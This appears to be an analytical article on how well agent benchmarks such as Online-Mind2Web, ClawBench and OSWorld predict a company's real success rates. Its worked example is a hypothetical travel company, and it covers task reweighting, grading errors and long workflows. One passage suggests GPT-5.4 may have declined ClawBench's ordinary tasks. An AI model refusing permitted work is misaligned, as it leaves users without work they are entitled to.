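predicted success rate = Σ wₜ × sₜ

Here wₜ is the share of the deployment's tasks of type t, sₜ is the agent's benchmark success rate on that type, and the sum runs over all types. Pollsters make the same kind of adjustment when a sample contains too many people from one age group.

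The travel company's tasks are 60% bookings and refunds, 25% changes on suppliers' websites and 15% reconciliations. Suppose it is comparing two agents with these success rates:

| | Bookings and refunds | Supplier websites | Reconciliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Agent B | 70% | 70% | 30% |

For agent A, the prediction is 0.60 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 20 = 63.5%. For agent B, it is 0.60 × 70 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.15 × 30 = 64%. With the same agents and the same abilities, a benchmark with equal numbers of the three types would put B ahead, 56.7% to 50%, while one that tested only bookings would put A ahead by 10 points.

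Another travel company, whose tasks are 80% bookings, 15% supplier changes and 5% reconciliations, should expect 72.5% from A and 68% from B. A has the higher prediction whenever the share of bookings is larger than the share of reconciliations plus twice the share of supplier changes. The first company is so close to this threshold that A would have the higher prediction if just two in every hundred of its tasks were bookings instead of supplier changes.

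The half-point difference is also far smaller than the error in the success rates. If each rate came from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, chance alone would give each prediction a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between the predictions would have a standard error of about 6 points if the two agents' chance errors were independent. The first company should treat A and B as tied on this measure and choose on other grounds, such as price or how badly each can fail.

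Weighting each type of task by its share of the number of tasks predicts how many tasks will succeed. To predict how much staff time the agent could save, the company needs to weight by share of working time instead. Suppose a booking or supplier change takes an employee 5 minutes and a reconciliation takes an hour. Reconciliations then make up about 68% of the working time, and the predictions fall to 36.4% for agent A and 42.8% for agent B. Agent B's advantage on reconciliations now matters much more. The time spent checking and repairing failed tasks would still have to be subtracted from the saving.

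### When the benchmark omits a type of task

Reweighting works only if every type of task in the deployment also appears in the benchmark. Suppose the travel company can find success rates for bookings and supplier websites but not for reconciliations. If it drops reconciliations and rescales the other two shares to add up to 100%, it in effect assumes that each agent does as well on reconciliations as on the rest of its work. Agent A's predicted success rate is then 71.2% and agent B's is 70.0%. Both predictions are at least 6 points higher than they were with reconciliations included, and the agents have switched order.

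Giving a range would be more honest. If agent A failed every reconciliation, it would succeed on 60.5% of the company's tasks, and if it completed every one, it would succeed on 75.5%. The range for B is 59.5% to 74.5%. These ranges are too wide to tell which agent is better. Because their width comes from uncertainty about reconciliations, a small test of reconciliations would improve the forecast more than another leaderboard of booking tasks.

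Benchmarks will often lack the types of task found in deployments outside computing. A law firm could reweight a benchmark's results only if the benchmark included legal tasks and reported their success rate separately. Legal work makes up so little of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined that many of them have no legal results to reweight.

### When success within a type does not carry over

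For the score to predict performance, the agent must also succeed as often on the company's tasks of a given type as on the benchmark's. These success rates may differ even when the benchmark includes every type of task the company has, in exactly the same proportions.

Suppose that 80% of the benchmark's booking tasks are simple ones involving one supplier, and the other 20% are packages that combine several. Agent A succeeds on 90% of the simple tasks and 40% of the packages, which averages to the 80% in the table above. Agent B succeeds on 72% and 62%, which averages to 70%. At the travel company, however, half of the bookings are packages, so A's success rate there is 65% and B's is 67%. Putting these rates into the formula changes the overall predictions from an apparent tie to a clear lead for B, with 62.2% against 54.5% for A.

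The company can fix this failure by treating simple bookings and packages as separate types. But each split leaves fewer tasks per type, which makes the success rates less certain. A benchmark with 50 booking tasks would have only ten packages, so one task would change the success rate for packages by 10 percentage points. Splitting also doesn't help when a difference affects every task, such as when real customers are vaguer than the simulated ones.

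A company should therefore split a task type only where it has reason to expect different success rates. Task length is a good basis for splitting, because success falls sharply as tasks get longer. Unusual rules are another, since τ-bench's agents depended far more on the written policy in the airline tasks than in the retail ones.

### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

A benchmark built from real requests ought to have the best chance of meeting both conditions. RealReplicaBench, later called CommerceAgentBench, comes from the team behind Accio, the trading site Alibaba.com's agent for merchants. The team started with about 1.6 million conversations. *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, by the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, describes how the team extracted 200,000 workflows, reduced them to about 2,000 with high commercial value, and kept 107 that it could reproduce in a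 test and whose results it could judge definitively.

The surviving tasks are much messier than Mia Li's flight. In one, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a laptop-stand project forward that day. The project's requirements are scattered over ten emails and change along the way. The agent must find the cheapest qualified offer among 20 suppliers. Some suppliers write from several addresses, and some unrelated suppliers have nearly identical names. The agent also has to save a draft reply, schedule a meeting, write a summary file and flag three suspicious requests to change bank details. In another task, which resembles the travel company's reconciliations, the agent combines a month of orders from three marketplaces, each with its own format, and works out the profit on every product.

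*Occamy-1.0 (2026)*, a report on a model tested on the benchmark, explains that each task runs in its own container, an isolated software environment. The agent has to change something there or produce a file. A program then checks the result, sometimes with help from a language model. Dana's task has 23 groups of checks, and the agent scores only if it passes them all. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each group would complete the task only about half the time. A merchant who reviews the agent's work before it goes out might easily correct one wrong label, so the score could understate how useful the agent would be to that merchant.

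The blogger reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed 65 of the 107 tasks, or 60.75%. *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, by Alibaba.com's president, Kuo Zhang (2026), gives a best result of 61.7%, or one more task. Only about one workflow in 1,900 became a task, and this selection changed the mix of tasks, so neither figure estimates the share of merchants' requests that an agent could complete.

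Each filter probably changed the mix of tasks in a different way. Selecting for commercial value favours costly decisions over the small, routine requests that merchants may make most often. If routine requests are easier, the benchmark score underestimates performance in everyday use. Requiring a definite result makes the score overestimate that performance if it removes work where even experts would disagree, such as how hard to press a supplier on price. Requiring reproducibility excludes work that depends on how a live website or another person responds. Reweighting the 107 tasks cannot make up for kinds of work that the filters removed altogether.

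Kuo Zhang writes that the team sorted the work into seven categories. The score is the number of tasks passed divided by 107, so a category's weight depends on how many of its tasks survived the selection. If Alibaba.com published each category's share of the original 200,000 workflows, along with the success rates, outsiders could at least correct for the selection's effect on those weights. A merchant would still need to know each category's share of its own work, since one that sells yoga mats from a single warehouse has little use for an agent that plans complex freight routes.

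The best model also varied by category. One came first on requests for quotations and market research, another on claims settlement and listing compliance, and a third on publishing products and handling returns. Zhang concludes that the choice of model should depend on the job. That is plausible, but each of the seven categories has only about 15 of the 107 tasks, and a success rate of 60% on 15 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If three models were equally good, different ones would almost certainly come first in different categories by chance. Alibaba.com also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells an agent designed for commerce.

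*E-Commerce Bench* gives a more striking example of how the choice of weights can affect a ranking. It has 18 models run a simulated business and compares them on seven measures, including the business's assets at the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning a starting 100,000 into 1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. A merchant who can absorb occasional losses might choose it for its profits, while one that a single large fraud could ruin should probably choose another model.

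### What people build with language models

A buyer who wants to reweight a benchmark score first needs to know what share of its own workload each type of task makes up. Public information about real workloads offers only a rough guide. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications into automated workflows. Each template contains at least one language model. One template checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, uses a model to sort new messages into categories such as urgent or billing, and drafts a reply in a separate step.

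Text generation was the language model's main task in 31.1% of the templates, followed by extracting information in 18.3%. Planning and carrying out a series of actions, which WebArena, OSWorld and τ-bench test, came third at 16.6%. Classification accounted for 9.7% and answering questions for 8.5%. The templates have about 17 working steps on average, and in many of them the model handles one part of a larger process while ordinary software does the rest. A company with such a workflow needs to know how well a model drafts a reply or reads an invoice, and an agent benchmark that grades an entire job may measure this poorly.

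These percentages are shares of designs, which could differ greatly from shares of actual use. A workflow that runs every 15 minutes runs about 2,900 times in a 30-day month, while a monthly report runs once, yet each counts as one template. Tang and colleagues also removed duplicates, so a design that hundreds of people had copied would count only once. Publicly shared templates may also differ from what companies build for themselves. The study is good evidence of the variety of work that people try to automate, but the travel company should not use its percentages as weights.

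The company's own records, such as support tickets and booking logs, are a better source, and it can also draw its trial tasks from them. Someone still has to sort the records into types, and Tang and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on the sorting method. They tested three automatic methods on 200 hand-labelled templates. Keyword rules were right only 40.5% of the time, because words such as "extract" and "process" appear in descriptions of all kinds of work. A ready-made text classifier was right 14.5% of the time. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a newer language model, was right 96% of the time when given a summary of each workflow, and most of its errors were borderline cases. The travel company's choice between agents A and B can depend on how two tasks in a hundred are classified, so it should check a few hundred labels by hand before relying on the shares.

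## Web benchmarks: copied sites and live sites

A quarter of the travel company's tasks are changes on suppliers' websites, such as moving a guest's nights on a hotel's booking page. Even a benchmark with exactly those tasks in the right proportions could give a misleading score, because its websites may not behave like the suppliers'. A real hotel site may require a login, cover the page with a cookie notice, redesign its calendar overnight or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Submitting a change on a real site also alters the guest's actual booking.

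### Recorded pages, copies and live sites

Some benchmarks use recorded pages. Mind2Web (2023) saved the pages that people visited while doing 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites. The agent sees a saved page, proposes an action and gets credit if the action matches what the person did. It cannot explore, and a different route that would have worked counts as a mistake. Other benchmarks, such as WebArena, use self-hosted copies of websites, where the agent can go anywhere and submit anything. The rest use live websites.

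| Design | What it usually leaves out | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Exploration, pages that respond to the agent, any finished result | Identical every time |
| Self-hosted copies | Bot checks, pop-ups, changing layouts, most of the variety of real sites | Resets to the same starting state |
| Live sites | Payments and other final submissions, and often sites with strong bot checks | Changes with the date, the place and the site |

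Tasks on live websites go out of date quickly. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks about two years after the benchmark's release and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded solution.

Some designers have tried to make copied sites messier. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated websites that use images, product details and news text from real ones, with pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays added. *StressWeb* (2026) tests which disturbances make an agent fail by adding them to controlled sites. The cause of a failure is harder to tell on a live site, where several things may go wrong at once. But designers can only add the disturbances they think of, and a commercial bot-detection service is hard to imitate.

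### The fall from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected the test was too easy and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites. They ran six agents, starting each on the right website and telling it not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

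OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. SeeAct, from early 2024, did slightly better than the other three, which were released later.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) collects the WebVoyager scores that developers published for their agents and what they disclosed about their methods. Three of those agents were also in the Online-Mind2Web test.

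| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager | Who graded WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | A program, with people rechecking the runs it did not pass | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87% | Not disclosed | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | People | 28.0% |

This comparison doesn't show how an agent's performance changes between copied sites and live ones, because WebVoyager's sites are live too. The tasks, grading and choice of sites all changed at once.

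Online-Mind2Web's tasks are harder than WebVoyager's. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. Human graders found that it solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), one Qwen model averaged 8.0 steps per task on WebVoyager and 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web, where it also succeeded less often.

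Lenient grading inflated some of the earlier scores. WebVoyager's automatic judge considers the agent's final answer, so an agent can pass by describing results it never found. The judge agreed with people on only 74% to 79% of runs, depending on which model it used. Browser Use's developers had people recheck only the runs that their program had marked as failed or unknown, so rechecking could raise the score but not lower it. They also dropped 55 tasks as impossible. If those had counted as failures, their 89% score would have been about 81%.

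Agent-E's score fell by 45 points. People had graded all 643 of its WebVoyager runs, so automatic grading cannot explain the fall. A single person graded each task and may have been generous, but harder tasks and different sites probably account for most of the drop.

Akkil and colleagues retested Operator on WebVoyager's own websites, with stricter rules and human graders, and it succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks. So about 18 points of Operator's 26-point drop appeared on the same websites. They had also replaced some of the easiest tasks, so the 18 points reflect changes in grading, procedure and difficulty. Only about 7 points came with the further move to Online-Mind2Web's tasks and sites.

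Nobody has run the same tasks on both sets of sites, so the effect of the sites alone is unknown. It could be large for a particular buyer. In the retest, Operator succeeded on every task on Apple's website but on only 35% of those on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, chance would typically move the Booking.com figure by about 8 points, far less than the 65-point gap. The Booking.com result is much more relevant to a travel company than the average.

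The order of the agents also changed. Browser Use was 2 points ahead of Operator on WebVoyager but 31 points behind it on Online-Mind2Web. The developers had graded their own agents on WebVoyager in different ways, and a buyer who relied on that order would have picked the wrong agent, even though a leaderboard's order is often more reliable than its percentages.

### Small decisions about procedure

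Running a benchmark on live sites requires many decisions that a resettable copy avoids, and Akkil and colleagues found that developers had made them differently. For example, more than 75 WebVoyager tasks contained dates that had passed. Agent-E's team moved the dates forward by eight months, while many others did not explain how they handled them. The choice of new dates affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant one.

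The location of a test also affects its results. A visitor from the European Union may have to dismiss a cookie notice that an American never sees, and the sports site ESPN shows different menus in different countries. Agent-E's team ran its test from India, but most developers did not say where they ran theirs. Some developers counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and others did not report how they treated it. The team behind the agent Skyvern changed a request for a recipe with five stars to one with at least 4.5, which is much easier to find.

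The revised benchmark standardizes these choices. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets the task's dates a certain number of days ahead. A person may solve a CAPTCHA. The tester may repeat a run after an outage or a block, but not after the agent makes a mistake. Two people grade each task against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

The difference between 87% and 68.6% shows how much a score can depend on procedure. It doesn't show which rule mattered most, because all the rules changed together and OpenAI did not disclose its own. Akkil and several colleagues work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, so they were also testing a competitor's product, but outsiders can check their written criteria and recorded runs.

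Some of these rules matter more to companies than to researchers. In the original WebVoyager, an agent that got stuck on one site could go to another or to a search engine. But a company often restricts its agent to approved sites, and the travel company's agent can't move a guest's booking on a different hotel's website.

### Scores above 90%

Agents have improved a great deal since Xue and colleagues ran their test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a 92.8% success rate on Online-Mind2Web for that model, which dates from early 2026. Steel.dev, which sells browser software for agents, keeps a list of results titled *Online-Mind2Web*. It includes two other systems at about 90%, and Browser Use's newer cloud product leads with 97.0%.

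Princeton University runs a separate leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, where the best system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and scores only 42.33%. The newest model listed dates from August 2025, and the Princeton team has paused adding new ones, so the scores are useful as history but don't show how well the systems a company can buy today perform.

Steel.dev notes that Browser Use and OpenAI used different automatic judges, so their scores above 90% are not directly comparable. In the original study, human graders passed 61.3% of Operator's runs. An automatic judge built by Xue and colleagues passed 71.8% of the same runs when it used GPT-4o and 58.3% when it used o4-mini. Differences that large could easily reorder systems scoring 90%, 93% and 97%, but they could not account for a rise from 42% to 93%, so most of the improvement is probably real. On the official *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, OSU NLP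 Group lists human and automatic grades separately and tells developers to keep the agent's own statements from the judge.

The maintainers also updated 46 of the test's 300 tasks between November 2025 and early January 2026, according to the dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web*. In the largest batch, they replaced 36 tasks that no longer worked or whose sites had CAPTCHAs. The replacements are of similar difficulty, but replacing blocked tasks limits the benchmark to sites that agents can access, so a score of 93% doesn't show how often the travel company's suppliers will block its agent. The maintainers plan to revise the simple tasks once scores approach the maximum, so a lower score in future may not mean a worse agent.

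Scores on live sites drift as the websites change. A buyer comparing agents can reduce this effect by testing them all at the same time. For this reason, *RMSWeb* (2026) ran every model within the same period and every task three times.

### ClawBench and the final button

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks only require the agent to find something, while the travel company's supplier tasks require it to change something. Such tasks are harder to test on a live site without placing real orders, but *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, appointments and job applications, on 144 live platforms.

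One task is to buy a cleanser and a serum from an online skincare shop. A person first completes the purchase and marks the final request, which would send the order to the shop. When an agent later does the task, its clicks and searches reach the real site, but software in the browser records any request that matches the marked one and blocks it before it reaches the shop. This worked in all 153 human runs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then grades the agent's run as pass or fail by comparing it with the person's. Its verdicts matched a human reviewer's for 93% of the runs checked from one model and 85% from another.

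Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a code sent to a phone, an identity check or a payment they could not safely stop, along with tasks that had more than one irreversible step. Changing a hotel booking would therefore not qualify if the hotel's site made the travel company cancel the old booking before making a new one. The test also cannot show what happens after the agent presses the button, such as the hotel's system replying that the room is no longer available.

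Many runs also passed without a captured request. The eight models passed about 215 of their 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the interception, so at least about 104 passes came from runs that never sent the marked request. The rules allow this if the agent has done everything required and something then blocks it at an accepted end point. In those cases the pass depends on the judge's reading of the run, not on the contents of an order.

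Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%, and 68 of the 153 tasks went unsolved by any model. The table compares two of the models' results with their results on other benchmarks. Sonnet's desktop score comes from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, and GPT-5.4's other scores come from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Sites and tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
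| OSWorld-Verified | Sandboxed desktop | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| WebArena-Verified | Copied websites | – | 67.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites, mostly finding things | – | 92.8% |
| ClawBench | Live websites, submitting things | 33.3% | 6.5% |

GPT-5.4 did better on Online-Mind2Web's live sites than on WebArena's copied sites, so live sites aren't necessarily harder. The task and whether the site blocks the agent can matter more.

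The 6.5% is a poor measure of how well GPT-5.4 uses websites. Zhang and colleagues ran all eight models in the same scaffold, and GPT-5.4's median run contained four tool calls and no outgoing web requests. In at least half of its runs, it stopped without loading a page, so pop-ups and bot checks can't have caused those failures. The model may have declined the tasks or worked badly with that scaffold, and a buyer would need to know which.

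Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failures on live sites. They found that bot checks contributed to eight and trouble logging in or signing up contributed to five. In seven, the agent did nearly all the work but stopped before the final submission. With the skincare order, for example, it put both products in the basket, went to the checkout and stopped partway through typing the street address. In four of the 26, it chose the wrong product, such as a box of 20 chicken nuggets instead of two boxes of 10.

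If the 26 failures are typical and every run that met a bot check would otherwise have passed, Sonnet's success rate without bot checks would have been roughly 54%. Counting the login failures as passes too raises that to at most about 67%. Both figures are upper estimates, since an agent that gets past a bot check can still buy the wrong thing. Access problems could still account for much of the gap between ClawBench and the sandboxed tests.

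The study tested models from early 2026 or before, and current agents may well do better. In July 2026, Steel.dev still listed Sonnet's 33.3% as the top ClawBench score, although it ranked newer models first on other benchmarks.

### What copies do better

Bot blocking is the strongest reason not to assume that live scores are more realistic. A hotel that wants the travel company's business may give it a partner account and let its agent past the bot checks. Benchmark failures caused by CAPTCHAs are irrelevant to that deployment, and a copied site without bot checks may be closer to its real conditions than the public website is.

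Copied sites also let testers measure consistency. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) gave agents 68 fixed office tasks three times each. The agents completed 66% of the tasks at least once but only 29% all three times. Those tasks used files rather than websites, but web agents may be just as inconsistent. On a live site, a tester who sees one success and two failures cannot be sure whether the agent's behavior or the site changed. Tasks that change data are also harder to repeat on a live site. After an agent moves a guest's booking to other nights, someone has to move it back before the next attempt, whereas a copy can be reset.

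A tester who controls the site can inspect its database, which makes exact grading possible, but the grading rules can still be wrong. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study in which people regraded some WebArena runs. People passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's runs, while the benchmark's own rules passed 30.8%. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than a Qwen model under human grading but 4 points lower under the rules.

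### Matching the design to the deployment

The choice between copied and live sites should depend first on the agent's access. If the agent will have accounts and permission on every site it uses, the company can rely mainly on copies and should ask vendors to separate blocked runs from other failures in any live score. If it will visit public websites like any other visitor, it will have to deal with blocking, and only a live test can show how often that happens. If staff will be available to solve CAPTCHAs or read out codes from a phone, a test that allows the same help is fairer.

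The number of sites matters nearly as much. An agent that works on three supplier portals needs to succeed on those three, and an average over 136 other sites is weak evidence that it will. In OpenAI's announcement, a customer reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time across about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association portals. OpenAI chose the quotation, but it still contrasts usefully with the same model's 6.5% on ClawBench. A company whose agent uses a few stable portals would do best to test it on faithful copies or the suppliers' own test sites. If the agent uses hundreds of sites that change without notice, the company needs recent results from live sites.

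The choice between copied and live sites also depends on the agent's final action. A company can safely test an agent that looks up room prices on live sites as often as it likes. If the agent cancels bookings, the company should use a copy to measure how consistently it chooses the right booking, and a live run with the final action intercepted to check whether it reaches the cancel button. Recorded pages are of little use for either, because the agent never finishes a task on them. They are better suited to developers who want to check quickly whether a new version still recognises the right thing to click.

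The travel company could therefore divide its supplier changes into two groups. For the large hotel chains where it has partner accounts, results from copied sites are the better guide, provided the copies include similar booking forms. For the small hotels it reaches through their public pages, it should look for results from live sites on tasks that end in a submission, and count a blocked agent as a failure.

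## Desktop benchmarks: short tasks and long workflows

The remaining 15% of the travel company's tasks are invoice reconciliations, and desktop benchmarks are the closest public evidence on this kind of work. Most tasks in OSWorld, the best-known one, take a person a few minutes, and leading agents now complete more than 80% of the benchmark's tasks. The median task in its successor takes a person about 1.6 hours, and the best published result is about 44%.

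### What OSWorld's tasks require

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after its July 2025 repair. One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a sample. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks and keyboard commands, and only 12% take more than 20. A typical task is to fill the background of an already open image with green. One of the long tasks, at 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet, which is much closer to a reconciliation.

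Many tasks can also be done with little or no clicking. An agent can do about 15% of them with terminal commands alone, and another 30% largely with commands and short Python programs. For example, it can run a script to fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value above. OSWorld's grader checks only the final state, so a scripted solution passes if the result is correct. A high score may therefore partly reflect programming skill, which would help with reconciliations in spreadsheets but not in an accounting package whose files the agent can't access.

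Other tasks are hard mainly because their wording is vague. In one, the agent is told to align a text box to the right. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was clear enough to follow, since it could mean the box or the text inside it. Office workers get vague requests too, but they can ask their colleagues what they meant.

Scores from different dates are hard to compare. The July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and grading functions, and the maintainers had changed another 10% or so of the instructions by the time of the review. About 10% of the tasks still depend on live websites.

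### Errors among the recorded failures

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Some graders are too strict. For example, one car-rental task gives only the dates, but its grader fails any agent that doesn't set both times to noon. Other graders are too lenient. In one task, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

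*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) measured how often recorded failures are wrong, using 150 failed runs from five web and desktop benchmarks. Two language models judged from the screenshots and actions whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people independently judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work, and in the other seven the task was broken.

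For OSWorld, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong (17.5%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 29%). One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. These judgments are uncertain. On the 104 runs that all reviewers assessed, one model labeled 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, while one group of people labeled 20.2% wrong.

Correcting 17.5% of failures would raise a score from 20% to 34%, but from 83% only to 86%. That proportion will probably rise as agents improve, because they stop failing the sound tasks and faulty ones make up more of the remaining failures. If 10% of OSWorld's tasks wrongly failed correct work, they would account for more than half of the failures of a system that scored 83%. That is an upper estimate, because some errors pass bad work instead. Dong and colleagues did not audit passes, so nobody knows how far the two kinds of error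 cancel out.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for the repaired version. In August 2026 it listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%. The difference is about 15 tasks and could easily be due to which faulty tasks each system happened to pass.

### The same models on longer work

XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a much harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues, describes 108 workflows that use desktop applications and 31 self-hosted websites. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a PDF guide, extracting the right amount from messy receipts, tracing orders through email and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. The agent also has to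 notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A simulated user answers its questions.

A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the workflows, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The mix of workflows therefore doesn't represent any particular workplace. Research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of it.

Several models have results on both benchmarks. Most of the OSWorld-Verified scores in the table come from Yutori, and most of the OSWorld 2.0 scores come from Yuan and colleagues. The two results for Claude Opus 5 on the longer workflows come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark.

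| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 44.3% and 31.4% | 77.7% and 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The short tasks separated the two Opus models from the other four, but they were little help in comparing models within either group. The Opus models tied on OSWorld-Verified, yet the newer one completed at least one and a half times as many long workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest on the short tasks, but its partial score on the long workflows was nearly twice that of the three models just above it. A buyer choosing among similar systems would have learned almost nothing from OSWorld-Verified about which could handle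 long work.

The 44.3% figure needs some caution. Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort and does not explain the gap between them. Steel.dev notes that the June and August releases of the benchmark have different tasks and grading, which may be part of the reason. The exact figure, 44.33%, also equals 43 completions out of 97 tasks, while no whole number of completions out of 108 gives that percentage. If 11 tasks are missing and the agent would have failed them all, its success rate on the full 108 would be 39.8%.

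Steel.dev also lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. Neither list includes Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best result has roughly doubled since June, so systems now available may well do better than any in the table.

### Full and partial completion

OSWorld 2.0 grades each workflow on an average of 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints an agent satisfies. An agent that failed one checkpoint in every workflow could have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. An agent that completed half the workflows perfectly and never started the rest would score 50% on both.

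The travel company should use the binary score if the agent's work takes effect without review, for instance if a finished reconciliation triggers supplier payments. If an accountant reviews every reconciliation, partially correct work may still save time, as long as the errors are easy to find. When totals disagree, the accountant can tell that something is wrong, but not where. Without such a check, finding one wrong field among 27 could take nearly as long as redoing the job. A partial score of 78% therefore doesn't mean that the agent saves 78% of the work.

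Developers sometimes publish only the partial score. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev says this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it is not comparable with an 83% success rate on OSWorld-Verified.

The limit on an agent's steps can matter as much as the scoring. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% with 150 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 has 20.3%. With 500 steps, both score about 49%. Cost matters too. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed workflow. GPT-5.5 completed fewer workflows but cost about $26 per attempt, or less than $200 per completed workflow. Neither per-workflow figure includes the cost of dealing with failures.

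### Errors over twenty stages

Suppose a workflow has n stages and an agent succeeds at each with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The probability that it completes the whole workflow is

pⁿ

With p = 0.95, an agent completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of 20-stage workflows. At 99% per stage it would complete 82%, and at 90% only 12%. Two agents that differ by a few percentage points on short tasks can therefore differ by tens of points on long ones. To complete 90% of 20-stage workflows, an agent must succeed at about 99.5% of the stages.

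Stages are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic when successes cluster in the same workflows. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of stages in half of its workflows and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes 48% of the workflows. Clustering on OSWorld 2.0 is extreme. If Claude Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently, at its average rate of 54.8%, it would have completed about one workflow in ten million, but it completed about one in five. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, so an error at one stage need not ruin the result.

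The formula overestimates workflow completion when an agent that succeeds at 95% of separate short tasks does worse inside a long one. A short task usually starts from a correct state and has the necessary details in its instruction, but the twentieth stage of a workflow may depend on something the agent read 200 steps earlier. If the success rate is 95% for each of the first ten stages and 85% for each of the last ten, the agent completes only 12% of its workflows. A step limit also lowers success in later stages, because extra attempts at an early stage leave fewer steps for them.

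When one wrong amount makes every later calculation wrong, the workflow has already failed at the first error, and the later errors reduce only the partial score. This case is therefore not an example of the second problem.

### A check on mocked business systems

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough test of the formula. It has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date, and 90 complex ones, such as copying customer details from a spreadsheet into forms. Forty of the tasks use imitations of business software, including SAP, Workday, Salesforce and the expense system Concur. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for the simple tasks and 41.4 for the complex ones, about 7.4 times as many. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the success rate on complex tasks would be the simple-task rate raised to the power 7.4.

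| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks, predicted | Complex tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 5% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 7% | 10.5% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 6% | 11.9% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 14% | 18.4% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 30% | 19.4% |
| People new to the software | 97.9% | 85% | 61.2% |

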